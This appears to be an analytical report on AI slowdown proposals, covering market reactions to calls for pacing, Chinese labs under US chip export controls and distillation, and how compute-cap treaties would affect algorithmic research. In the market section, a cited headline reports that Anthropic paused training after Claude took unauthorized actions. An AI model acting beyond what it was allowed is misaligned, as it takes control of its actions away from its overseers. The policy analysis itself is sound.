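One chipmaker's disappointing results hurt share prices more than a joint appeal for a slowdown from the heads of four leading laboratories. Nvidia's shares also moved more on company news. On 27 August the company forecast revenue growth of about 70% and gained $441.5 billion in market value, according to 第一财经's *AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026). On 14 September, when calls for a slowdown hit chip stocks, it lost $176.6 billion, two fifths as much.

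The fall had also started before the weekend. Nvidia was worth $5.55 trillion on 4 September and $5.08 trillion at the close on 14 September. Adding back Monday's loss gives about $5.26 trillion on the Friday before Amodei's essay, so roughly three fifths of the decline came before the essay. Warnings about AI may have caused some of that earlier decline too, since an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had already resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. But Choe notes that investors had been worrying for some time that AI shares were too expensive.

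### Other news on the same day

Economists can best measure how markets react to news when it is a surprise and no other major news arrives at the same time. Amodei's essay was a surprise, but it coincided with other news that could move markets. Oil rose again after an attack on a Saudi pipeline, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly reached 5%. Traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that week at 88%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

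Oil and interest rates don't explain the day's trading well, because they affect nearly every company and the chip index fell 12 times as much as the S&P 500. Rising rates hurt growth companies more, since more of their expected profit lies far in the future, but several software companies with the same exposure gained that day, as did some of the biggest buyers of AI chips.

The effect of OpenAI's postponed share sale is harder to separate from that of the call for a slowdown. A company that raises less money buys fewer chips, so the delay could have hurt chipmakers and spared everyone else, as a slowdown would. The delay also makes it harder to interpret the fall in SoftBank's shares, which were the nearest thing to a public price for OpenAI. SoftBank had expected to turn some of its stake into cash, so part of the 10.7% fall must reflect the delay, but nobody can say how much.

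### Who lost and who gained

The gap between chip sellers and chip buyers is more informative than the size of the fall. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, for Fortune, that on Monday morning Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%. Amazon was down 1.6%. The gains seem to have lasted, because communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, closed 2.8% higher.

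Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained the gap to Roytburg. As long as AI keeps improving quickly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google must keep building data centres. If progress slows, they can stop building, fill the data centres they have and keep the cash they would have spent. Amazon's cash flow surged in a similar way after the pandemic, when it cut back on new warehouses. Luria therefore judged sellers of infrastructure, such as Nvidia and CoreWeave, far more exposed to a slowdown than their customers.

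The sellers furthest back in the supply chain did worst. Teradyne, which makes machines for testing chips, lost 13.3%. In Europe, Soitec, which makes specialised wafers, lost 12.6%; ASM International, which makes chip-making machines, lost 10%; and Siemens Energy, which supplies turbines to data centres, lost more than 8%. A likely reason is that these companies' sales depend on growth. If chip production stops rising, a factory still sells as many chips as last year but needs few new machines.

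The revenue chain left open whether investors would welcome a rule that spared companies ever larger training runs. On 14 September, investors seem to have welcomed that prospect for Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, as the rivalry model would predict.

Gains in software shares suggest the opposite. Intuit rose 5.5%, Adobe 5.3% and Autodesk 7.8%, after all three had fallen sharply on fears that AI rivals would undercut them. If investors now thought those rivals less dangerous, they must have expected AI companies to take less business from existing software, and so to earn less revenue than they had thought before. Unlike Google and Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have no large older business to offset such a loss.

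### What analysts thought would happen to spending

Analysts disagreed about whether spending on chips and data centres would fall. According to 樊, Steve Sosnick of the broker Interactive Brokers warned that a slowdown in this spending would have far-reaching effects on the economy, because the spending had driven the market's rise. Charu Chanana of the investment bank Saxo thought that share prices reflected expectations of rapid improvement in models as well as strong demand. She also worried about a glut of memory chips, since manufacturers in South Korea and Japan were planning enormous new factories.

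Deutsche Bank, by contrast, found it hard to imagine companies slowing down while their competitors pressed on. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, expected Meta and other developers to use any pause at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up, and said China wasn't slowing down at all. Z.ai, one of China's leading AI labs, raised $5 billion that weekend.

Deutsche Bank and Ives predicted that no real slowdown would take place, and neither argument would hold under a cap that bound every company in every country. Luria expected a real slowdown to cut spending, but he agreed that one wasn't under way. No laboratory had announced a moratorium on training, and he thought that either everybody would slow down or nobody would.

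A strategist at the broker Tiger Brokers expected demand for AI hardware to depend less on how often companies train new models and more on how heavily customers use them. A training cap would not limit this use, so if he is right, chipmakers would lose only part of their sales and AI companies could keep earning money from their existing models. But his argument concerns chips, and customers who use a model heavily today may still want a better one next year.

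Investors distinguish three meanings of "slowing down": companies release models less often, stop enlarging training runs, or cut spending on data centres. The first mostly delays sales, the second threatens demand for the most advanced chips, and the third reduces orders throughout the industry. A compute cap would impose the second. Investors had to price in all three together because nobody knew which one the laboratories meant.

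### From a share price to a probability

A fall in a share price combines how likely investors think an event is and how much damage they think it would do. As a rough rule,

fall in price ≈ rise in probability × loss if the event happens.

The chip index fell 5.4 percentage points more than the S&P 500 on 14 September. Suppose the call for a slowdown explains all of that difference and investors had one kind of slowdown in mind.

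| Loss in chip companies' value if the slowdown happens | Rise in probability that explains the fall |
|---|---|
| 20% | 27 points |
| 50% | 11 points |
| 80% | 7 points |

So the same fall in prices could reflect either a mild slowdown that became much more likely or a drastic one that remained improbable. The 11-point figure seems plausible for something like a binding cap, but the prices give no reason to prefer that row to the others. A bigger fall wouldn't show which row is right unless investors already agreed on what a cap would cost.

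The call was also much weaker than a cap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for outside evaluators inside companies, common standards and eventually coordination between governments. He wrote, "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress." In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Investors who read him carefully had little reason to expect a legal limit on training soon. Donald Trump had also dismissed the idea of new guardrails on the day the shares fell.

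Earlier that summer, both laboratories had paused some work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported Anthropic's pause on 1 September, after OpenAI's had become known. Nvidia's market value still rose slightly, from $5.49 trillion on 27 August to $5.55 trillion on 4 September. Investors apparently paid little attention to short pauses at single companies, which supports Luria's view that only a joint slowdown matters.

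A company that pauses alone can also lose customers to more capable rivals, which would not happen under a cap that constrained every company. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic in early September as competing to look cautious without slowing so much that customers left for a more capable rival. Market reactions to voluntary restraint may therefore overstate the loss that a universal cap would cause an individual laboratory, even if they understate the loss to the industry.

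### Borrowing costs and the November fall

The chip index seems to have recovered some ground after mid-September, since 24/7 Wall St. describes its fall on 15 October as wiping out nearly a month of gains. By then CoreWeave's shares were falling again after a 15% rout, and investors were also selling its bonds. Companies that build data centres borrow heavily, and falling bond prices make new borrowing more expensive. A bond that pays $9 a year yields 9% if it sells for $100 but 10% if its price falls to $90, and the company will then have to offer new lenders about 10% too.

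Higher borrowing costs did not necessarily mean that lenders had lost confidence in AI. The yield on ten-year US government bonds had risen from 3.97% before the war with Iran began in February to 4.98% in mid-September, so a company borrowing $10 billion would pay about $100 million more a year in interest even if lenders trusted it as much as before. Demand for chips also looked healthy. TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, had reported revenue growth of 41% days before the October fall.

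Higher borrowing costs make data centres more expensive, so laboratories pay more for compute. Their compute contracts are hard to cancel, so they have less money left for algorithmic research. A training cap would counter this by reducing the need to borrow, at least for the very largest clusters.

Technology shares fell again in November, and there are two competing explanations. One is that investors feared regulation after the midterm elections. That fear had some basis, because Berkowitz had reported in September that legislators thought cracking down on AI could win votes, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems. The other is that investors doubted revenue would ever match spending. Gartner, a research firm, put spending through 2030 at $7 trillion and revenue at $3.6 trillion.

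If regulation caused investors' reaction in November, that is further evidence that they expect limits on AI to cost them money. If the gap between spending and revenue caused it, a cap might even reassure them. The estimate for a frozen frontier, based on company accounts, was that the industry would lose 24% to 43% of expected revenue in the first year. Applied to Gartner's total, that is $0.9 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Spending is about twice revenue, so it would have to fall by only 12% to 22% to keep the gap from widening. However, the revenue shortfall would probably be larger by 2030, and much of the spending pays for data centres that serve customers, which a training cap doesn't restrict.

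Fear of regulation should hurt chip sellers and help the companies that buy from them, as on 14 September, whereas doubt about revenue should hurt both. The sale of CoreWeave's bonds fits either explanation, since Luria had named the company among those most exposed to a slowdown.

### What changed inside the laboratories

These prices don't measure research budgets. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose research depends most on AI revenue and outside money, had no publicly traded shares on 14 September. The companies that did, such as Alphabet and Meta, could pay for research with advertising revenue whatever happened to AI.

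The changes that laboratories disclosed that autumn concerned safety checks, training schedules and the timing of share sales. OpenAI put off its listing until 2027, and Altman said that it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic began working with outside evaluators, who have access much like an employee's. At the end of November, Amodei also disclosed a training delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), which is not a cut in research.

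Private investors, who fund OpenAI's research directly, didn't seem alarmed. Between March and November, the company's leaders endorsed a slower pace and postponed its listing, yet in November it was still raising money, at a much higher valuation than in March. This doesn't prove that investors thought a slowdown harmless, because sales had also grown quickly and investors may not have believed a slowdown would happen.

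Anthropic's listing will provide better evidence. Once its shares trade, their daily price will show how investors in a company that depends on selling AI models react to a serious move towards a binding cap. Its quarterly accounts will show whether research spending follows the share price.

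## Chinese laboratories under US chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese laboratories lost easy access to the best hardware but kept their customers, and the best-known ones could still raise money. Their experience is the closest thing to a real test of the scarcity effect. If a shortage of compute pushes money and talent into efficiency research, it should have done so at DeepSeek, which a Chinese hedge fund set up in 2023, and at Moonshot, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models.

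### Four years of controls

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia responds with weaker chips, such as the H800, that stay within the limits. |
| October 2023 | New rules cover more chips, including the H800. |
| December 2024 | Further rules target China's ability to make advanced chips itself. |
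| January 2025 | A worldwide licensing framework extends the controls to the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration withdraws it in May, before its main duties apply. |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell China the H20, another weakened chip. |
| November 2026 | Data centres abroad need a licence to rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. |

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) lists the rounds of export controls up to 2024. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes the framework that the US government withdrew.

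The latest rule closes a large gap. Until this November, a Chinese company could legally rent Nvidia's best chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Indonesia. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the licence requirement now applies to any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to 陳 (2026), *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*, which summarises reporting by Reuters. A cluster of that size running at 40% of its peak speed would take about four months to perform the 3×10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3. The rule therefore restricts computing on roughly the scale of MIRI's proposed cap, although it limits access to chips rather than the size of a training run.

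### How much less compute China has

The H100 also serves as a unit for comparing chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated each building's power supply from its cooling equipment and combined this with Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee and the world's largest, has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese site will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

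The difference in chip production is even larger. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

Chinese companies made up some of the difference by renting compute abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that they had remote access to the equivalent of about a million H100s this year, 12 times the capacity of the Inner Mongolian site. That is slightly less than Colossus 2 alone has, but a laboratory that could pay for compute abroad was much less short of it than the number of chips in China suggests.

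### Three ways to save compute

DeepSeek's two best-known efficiency techniques, one of which is a mixture of experts, appeared together in its V2 model in 2024. DeepSeek-V3 combined them with several others.

1. The designers split each large layer of the model into many smaller networks, called experts.
2. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a small router scores the experts and picks a few.
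3. Only those few process the token, so the rest of the model costs nothing for that step.

V2 had 236 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, but used only 21 billion for each token. According to DeepSeek's technical report, training it took 42.5% less chip time for the same amount of text than training the company's older model, which used all 67 billion of its parameters for every token. The saving was smaller than the 69% drop in active parameters, partly because chips spend time passing data between experts.

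It is hard to credit chip scarcity with the invention of mixture-of-experts models, since researchers at Google, which had plenty of chips, published the modern version in 2017. Scarcity may well have shaped DeepSeek's engineering, though. Its H800 chips had slower links between them than H100s, so it had an unusually strong reason to cut the traffic.

The other saving in V2, multi-head latent attention, concerns memory.

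1. To produce each new token, a model looks up stored numbers for every earlier token. In a long conversation, these numbers fill much of the chip's memory.
2. DeepSeek's method compresses the numbers for each token into a much shorter list and stores only that.
3. The model expands the list when it needs it, which takes a little extra calculation.

DeepSeek reported that the store was 93.3% smaller than in its older model, so each chip could serve more customers at once. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, the two designs cut inference costs enough to start a price war among Chinese developers.

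In a 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described how the second design began. A young researcher who had been studying how attention designs had changed over time thought of an alternative, and a team spent several months making it work. By this account, the idea came from curiosity. A shortage of chips may explain why the company funded the work, but so may the wish to undercut competitors, which it would have had without the shortage.

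Moonshot worked on the training procedure, which calculates after each batch of text how to change every parameter to reduce the model's errors. The usual method, AdamW, scales the change to each parameter separately. A newer one, Muon, treats a layer's parameters as a single matrix and evens out the changes so that a few strong patterns don't dominate. The model then learns more from each step. Moonshot reported in 2025 that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same result.

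Moonshot adapted Muon to large models, but Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, and several collaborators developed it in 2024 during an online contest to train a small model as fast as possible. The contest fixed both the hardware and the target, so entrants could win only with a better method. This somewhat supports the scarcity effect, though the entrants were competing more for reputation than for money, and no export control had forced them to.

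Other adaptations mostly made inference cheaper. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, describe how Tencent ran its Hunyuan-Large model on H20 chips, which the controls did not then cover, by using software and modelling techniques that got more out of weaker hardware. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, gives as examples the processing of many requests together and the use of separate chips for reading a question and writing the answer. These techniques lower a company's costs but don't reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, so they wouldn't require a government to lower a cap. (They do help a little with training, because part of modern training consists of having the model write answers and then grading them.)

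Some of the effort went into replacing American suppliers and saved no compute. DeepSeek worked with Huawei to make its models run well on Huawei's chips and wrote its own programming language to reduce its dependence on Nvidia's software. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

### Whether money was short

In the 2024 interview, Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had founded. Fortune (2025) reported that High-Flyer was still managing $8 billion despite losses after regulatory crackdowns. DeepSeek recruited from China's top universities and, according to another Fortune article (2025), paid about as well as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

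DeepSeek had refused outside investors for years, but by 2026 it needed their money to compete with ByteDance and with well-funded start-ups such as Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports that the company raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in late May. Its founder, Liang, supplied 20 billion of it, and the other investors included Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a national AI investment fund. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek was already seeking more money, partly for computing capacity.

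Minutes and a transcript of Liang's four-hour talk to the investors later circulated, but neither he nor DeepSeek has confirmed that they are genuine. According to the minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. The minutes also record Liang's view that the largest models had about 800 billion active parameters, roughly ten times as many as China's most advanced, and that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train one that size even if it spent the whole sum on compute. At the Inner Mongolian site's price of $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100-equivalents, $7.4 billion would buy about 94,000, or a twelfth of Colossus 2's total.

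For Chinese companies, a shortage of chips is hard to separate from a shortage of money, because export controls made compute more expensive. A company that can't afford a large run has the same reason to economise as one that can't buy the chips. A company under a training cap, by contrast, could have billions of dollars but no legal way to spend them on a larger run.

In the transcript, which The Low Down translated, Liang made the most direct statement of the scarcity effect by anyone running a laboratory. He said American companies hadn't learned to cut costs "because they don't have to do it". He had an interest in saying so, because he was selling shares in a company whose reputation depends on low costs.

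Other remarks in the same meeting fit the scarcity chain less well. Liang said that exploratory research needs very few chips and few full-time people, but many people thinking about the problem. If that is right, neither a shortage of compute nor a surplus of money would change the supply of new ideas much. He also said that half of the core researchers at DeepSeek, a laboratory famous for efficiency, were labelling data because it couldn't afford to buy as much expert labelling as American companies do, although later in the meeting he said that the obstacle was time, not capital.

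The laboratories rarely say who works on what, so it is hard to tell whether the number of people working on efficiency grew. Liang said that salaries were a small part of AI spending. A laboratory that spends relatively little on salaries can keep its researchers through a bad year, and it could have hired more of them before the controls if it had thought they were worth the money.

### What happened to published research

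For a broader measure, Jin and colleagues collected AI papers from 2022 to 2025 and searched their titles and abstracts for six topics related to scarce computing: smaller models, fine-tuning with little compute, faster inference, efficient training, lower memory use, and AI on phones and other small devices. They compared the gap between the numbers of Chinese and American contributions in each quarter with the gap in the third quarter of 2022, just before the first controls.

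China's output rose relative to America's. The areas named are fine-tuning with little compute, inference, compression and small devices. Efficient training, the topic closest to what a cap would encourage, is not among them.

Their measure is a difference in counts, which can rise without any change in what researchers choose to study. Suppose Chinese and American groups each write 1,000 AI papers, a tenth of them about efficiency. Chinese output then triples to 3,000 while American output grows to 1,500. If both still devote a tenth of their papers to efficiency, the gap goes from zero to 150 papers in China's favour. China's total output of AI papers grew much faster than America's in these years, so this growth must explain some of the increase.

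The effect of the controls is also hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released less than two months after the controls began in October 2022. Researchers everywhere then became more interested in large models and in ways to run them cheaply. Comparing China with the United States removes the increase in interest common to both countries, but Chinese groups started further behind and may have reacted more strongly.

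Jin and colleagues also measured how often developers copied software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in the weeks around four American policy announcements. Weekly copies of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project among developers they classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those they classed as American. They assigned developers to countries by the hour of the day, which is a crude method, and copying a project is more a sign of use than of invention. The result suggests that Chinese developers moved towards tools that foreign governments could not take away.

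Patent and company data provide similar evidence, but it is less directly about AI laboratories. Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), cited by Jin and colleagues, found that American restrictions seem to have encouraged Chinese companies to replace foreign technology with their own. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But demand for chips was booming in the same years and would probably have raised research budgets anyway.

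### Distillation from American models

Another explanation for China's rapid progress is that its laboratories trained their models on the outputs of American models. If that is how they kept up, their results provide little evidence about how scarce compute affects efficiency research.

American companies think Chinese laboratories have distilled their models on a large scale. According to 陳, Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million conversations with its Claude models that appeared to come from distillation campaigns, and it named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Yu (2026) reports in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that American critics had accused Moonshot in July of using distillation and export-controlled Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3.

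Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's performance came from original improvements in its architecture. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

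The most useful evidence comes from an internal discussion in October among DeepSeek researchers, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate. They estimated that if distillation became impossible, the gap between the best American and Chinese models would widen to nine months, from about three to six. Parekh (2026) describes the discussion in the newsletter *AI*, citing The Information's reporting.

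On that estimate, distillation is worth three to six months of progress. At Ho's central estimate of tenfold progress a year, that is equivalent to having 1.8 to 3.2 times as much compute. This is a substantial advantage, but too small to fully explain the results of laboratories that had far less compute than their American competitors. The conversion is rough because the yearly rate itself includes some gains from distillation.

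Distillation and efficiency research also partly overlap, because distillation is itself a response to scarcity. A laboratory that can't afford enough expert labelling can get some of the same data from a competitor's model, but this works only while the competitor's model is better.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Some laboratories avoided the shortage. Gupta and colleagues argued in 2024 that Chinese companies were using restricted chips as well as working around the rules. Parekh reports that renting chips abroad became more popular than smuggling them after the United States cracked down on smuggling about a year ago. The vast majority of Moonshot's Nvidia chips were in data centres outside China, and those chips were vital in training Kimi K3.

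K3 is therefore poor evidence for what a laboratory can do without good chips. DeepSeek-V3 is better evidence, since DeepSeek trained it on H800s. But even H800s were close to the best chips of their generation, except for the slower links between chips.

### Whether richer laboratories became just as efficient

The scarcity effect is real only if laboratories short of compute have improved their methods faster than laboratories with plenty of it. According to the minutes of the investor meeting, DeepSeek believed that it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies but had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power. This is weaker evidence for the effect than it seems, because a follower should need much less compute even if it has no special talent for saving it.

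At the same tenfold rate, anyone who reaches an ability 12 months after the leader needs a tenth as much compute, and anyone who reaches it 18 months later needs about a thirtieth. A twentieth is between the two. Progress of anywhere from 7 to 20 times a year would account for the whole saving. If progress is nearer to the bottom of Ho's range, at 2× a year, the delay would explain a saving of less than threefold, and DeepSeek would deserve a good deal of credit. (Liang was also comparing companies' total computing power, while Ho's estimate concerns the compute used to train a model.)

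Liang himself had earlier been much less flattering. In the 2024 interview, after nearly two years of export controls, he estimated that China's best laboratories needed about four times as much compute as the world's best to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to weaker model designs and training methods, and another factor of two to poorer use of data. If he was right, scarce compute had not yet made Chinese laboratories more efficient than American ones, and some of their later progress was catching up.

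Laboratories with more compute were improving their methods too, as OpenAI's smaller training run for GPT-5 showed. But they publish much less than DeepSeek, so outsiders have to guess at their techniques. Chinese laboratories may therefore look more inventive, compared with American ones, than they are.

### What happened when the shortage became worse

In the autumn of 2026 the American government and American AI companies made it much harder for Chinese laboratories to rent foreign chips and learn from American models. Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively in September. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it would stop all sales to China. The American government's rule on rented chips took effect two days later, though data centres already operating have 90 days to apply for a licence.

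The first visible result was a delay at Z.ai, which had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. A person with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that the delay was partly due to increasingly effective measures against distillation, and 陳 reports that the new rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The company has cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, rented more in Europe, and turned to Google's and Meta's models for distillation.

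Z.ai's other response looks more like the scarcity effect. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model of about 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design made it comparable to models of 2 to 3 trillion, about three or four times as large. But Z.ai can't have invented the design in the four days after the rule took effect. It must have been working on it already and released it when the larger model was late, much as Popp's energy inventors drew on existing ideas.

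Scarce compute may drive talent away from algorithmic research instead of drawing it in. A researcher at a leading Chinese technology company told The Information that he and many colleagues were thinking of leaving AI training altogether, according to Parekh. Efficiency research is more valuable to a company short of compute, but people who came to train the best models in the world may not want to do it.

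### How a global cap would differ

Chinese laboratories always had a better model to aim at and could expect a still better one within months. If a cap held everywhere, a laboratory 12 to 18 months behind would have about that much catching up left to do. It would then have to find new methods without a stronger model to learn from, as the leaders do now.

Chinese laboratories could win customers by catching up, and Parekh reports that Chinese models led usage on OpenRouter this year. Each gain in efficiency let a Chinese company offer a model close to the best American one for much less money. If a falling cap froze the frontier, companies could no longer gain customers by catching up with newer models, but they could still take customers from one another with lower prices or slightly better methods.

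Export controls are harsher than the proposed caps in that they limit the chips a company can use for any purpose, including experiments, while a cap on each training run would leave OpenAI or Google with all of its chips. DeepSeek had to test ideas on a small fraction of the hardware that American laboratories have. Companies under a cap would have both a strong reason to look for better methods and enough compute to test them, a combination that no Chinese laboratory has had. The Chinese case may therefore understate how quickly a rich company could improve its algorithms under a cap, if its funding held up.

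Funding for algorithmic research might be weaker under a cap than it was in China under export controls. Investors gave DeepSeek $7.4 billion while it was short of chips because they thought it could catch up with companies worth many times as much. Part of the money came from a state fund, and the Chinese government has treated AI as a contest with the United States. An agreement that bound both countries would reduce investors' potential returns and give the government less reason to fund the contest.

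An investor asked Liang how he would balance research against the demands of shareholders. He said that in the worst case, if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek would put everything into selling access to its existing models, and that this would be enough to support a listed company. A cap on training compute differs from that case because laboratories could still improve their methods.

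## What proposed agreements would leave profitable

Under a training cap, companies will fund algorithmic research only if the agreement allows it and they can still profit from it. Most published proposals combine a cap with rules about research, publication or the use of chips, and some of those rules would reduce the value of a better algorithm more than a fall in AI revenue would.

### Banning the research as well

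MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is the strictest proposal. Governments would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. Companies could keep selling access to existing models. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips, outside a monitored facility. Governments would also prohibit research that advances general AI, whoever paid for it.

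MIRI's researchers call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and give three reasons for doing it anyway. All three would still apply if the cap cut research budgets.

One is steady progress, which they put at 3× a year, the bottom of Barnett's range. MIRI thinks the halt might have to last decades. If lost revenue slowed progress to 1.7× a year, so that a year's gains took two years, the cap would still have to fall about 59,000-fold over 20 years, to 1.7×10^19 FLOP. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could finish a run of that size in about 12 hours. Less funding would delay this, but a treaty meant to last decades needs the research to nearly stop.

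Algorithmic progress also comes in jumps. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress. Governments might get little warning of the next such method. A smaller research budget makes a jump less likely in any given year but doesn't rule it out.

The third reason is that an approach other than deep learning might succeed with far less compute. Lost AI revenue would hardly affect research on such an approach if Liang is right that exploratory research needs few chips and few full-time people.

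The rule on training methods may matter more to companies. Inspectors would check that runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP use only approved methods, perhaps from a whitelist. A company that secretly found a way to train with a tenth of the compute couldn't use it in a monitored run without revealing it, so even undetected research would earn very little. Companies could still sell existing models and build narrow systems, such as self-driving software, which the draft exempts.

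That leaves governments as the most likely source of money. Barnett points out that a state unwilling to let inspectors into its military data centres may also refuse them access to classified AI research. There are so few top researchers that a state would find it hard to recruit them unnoticed. But restrictions on human researchers would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research, and OpenAI's researchers already use AI heavily.

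### Making companies publish

*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, takes almost the opposite approach. The United States and China agree on a verified slowdown and delay superintelligence until 2040. Training compute keeps growing and produces most of the improvement in AI, while governments hold back algorithmic progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that companies would publish almost everything about how they train models, though conversations with customers would stay private.

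Publication lowers the private reward for a discovery because the company pays for all of the research and its competitors get the result. The rivalry model from economic theory, with three companies competing for $100 billion, gives a sense of how much. Let λ be the share of each company's research that its rivals can use at once. Without any sharing, each company spends $11.1 billion. With sharing, each spends

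11.1 × (1 − λ)/(1 + 2λ) billion dollars.

The top of the fraction falls because a discovery gives less of a lead, and the bottom rises because each company gets some of what it needs free from the other two. If λ is 0.5, each company spends $2.8 billion. Including what it learns from its rivals, it can use $5.6 billion of research, half as much as before. If λ is 0.9, it spends $0.4 billion and can use $1.1 billion, a tenth as much as before.

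The model leaves out an effect that worries critics of the plan, which is that publication could make every later researcher more productive. In a discussion after the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that most advances in AI came from researchers giving their ideas away, and cited the paper that introduced the Transformer. To keep research progressing at the same pace, publication would have to double what each dollar of research achieves when λ is 0.5 and raise it tenfold when λ is 0.9. A doubling seems possible, but a tenfold gain seems much less likely. However, some funding doesn't depend on secrecy. Google paid for the Transformer out of its advertising profits, and DeepSeek has published its methods and still attracted $7.4 billion.

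The commenter preferred making it illegal to invest in AI research, donate to it or pay a researcher. A project member replied that restricting what researchers may tell each other would probably damage public debate about the risks, but was open to a stricter plan if it had political support.

Even with methods published, Plan A would keep a large part of the training data secret, and data may account for most of the recent gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's best public recipe and each year's best public dataset from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better models and training recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The largest runs in the study used only 10^19 FLOP, so the split could differ at the scale of real training runs. If it holds, a rule requiring companies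 to publish their methods would push them to spend on data, which they could keep secret, and algorithmic progress might slow much less than the rivalry model implies.

### Reserving chips for customers

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project also proposes measures that the United States could adopt alone. The simplest is a pause, during which companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers. A later stage would require them to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research with published code and results. They could use the remaining 5% for anything, including better algorithms.

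In 2025, OpenAI spent roughly $17 billion on compute, about $9 billion of it on research and $8 billion on serving customers. With the same total, the rule would require $11.9 billion for customers and $4.3 billion for safety, leaving $0.85 billion for everything else, less than a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research compute. Its revenue would not fall, so any fall in algorithmic progress would come from having too few chips for experiments. That makes the rule a very different policy from a cap on each training run.

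The extra chips for customers would bring in little money if every company had them. Given the short-run response to price that Demirer and colleagues estimated, companies would have to cut prices by about 30% to sell 49% more, and their revenue would rise only about 4%. A company might prefer to use less compute. OpenAI could have kept its $8 billion of customer compute and cut the total to $11.4 billion, saving a third of its bill. It could have spent the savings on researchers, but they would have had even fewer chips to test ideas on. In practice, long contracts for chips would make the cut difficult.

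An allowance set as a percentage of compute also grows with the company. If total compute triples every year, as OpenAI's roughly has, the 5% would equal the old spending on research compute after a little more than two years. The AI Futures Project also assumes that the 25% for safety research would improve AI abilities as much as spending another 5% directly on improving them.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, work out how companies would report these shares.

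1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the user and the purpose.
2. It converts the hours on different chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs into those that improve AI abilities and those that don't. Anything with some benefit to abilities counts as capabilities work, including experiments on algorithms and data.
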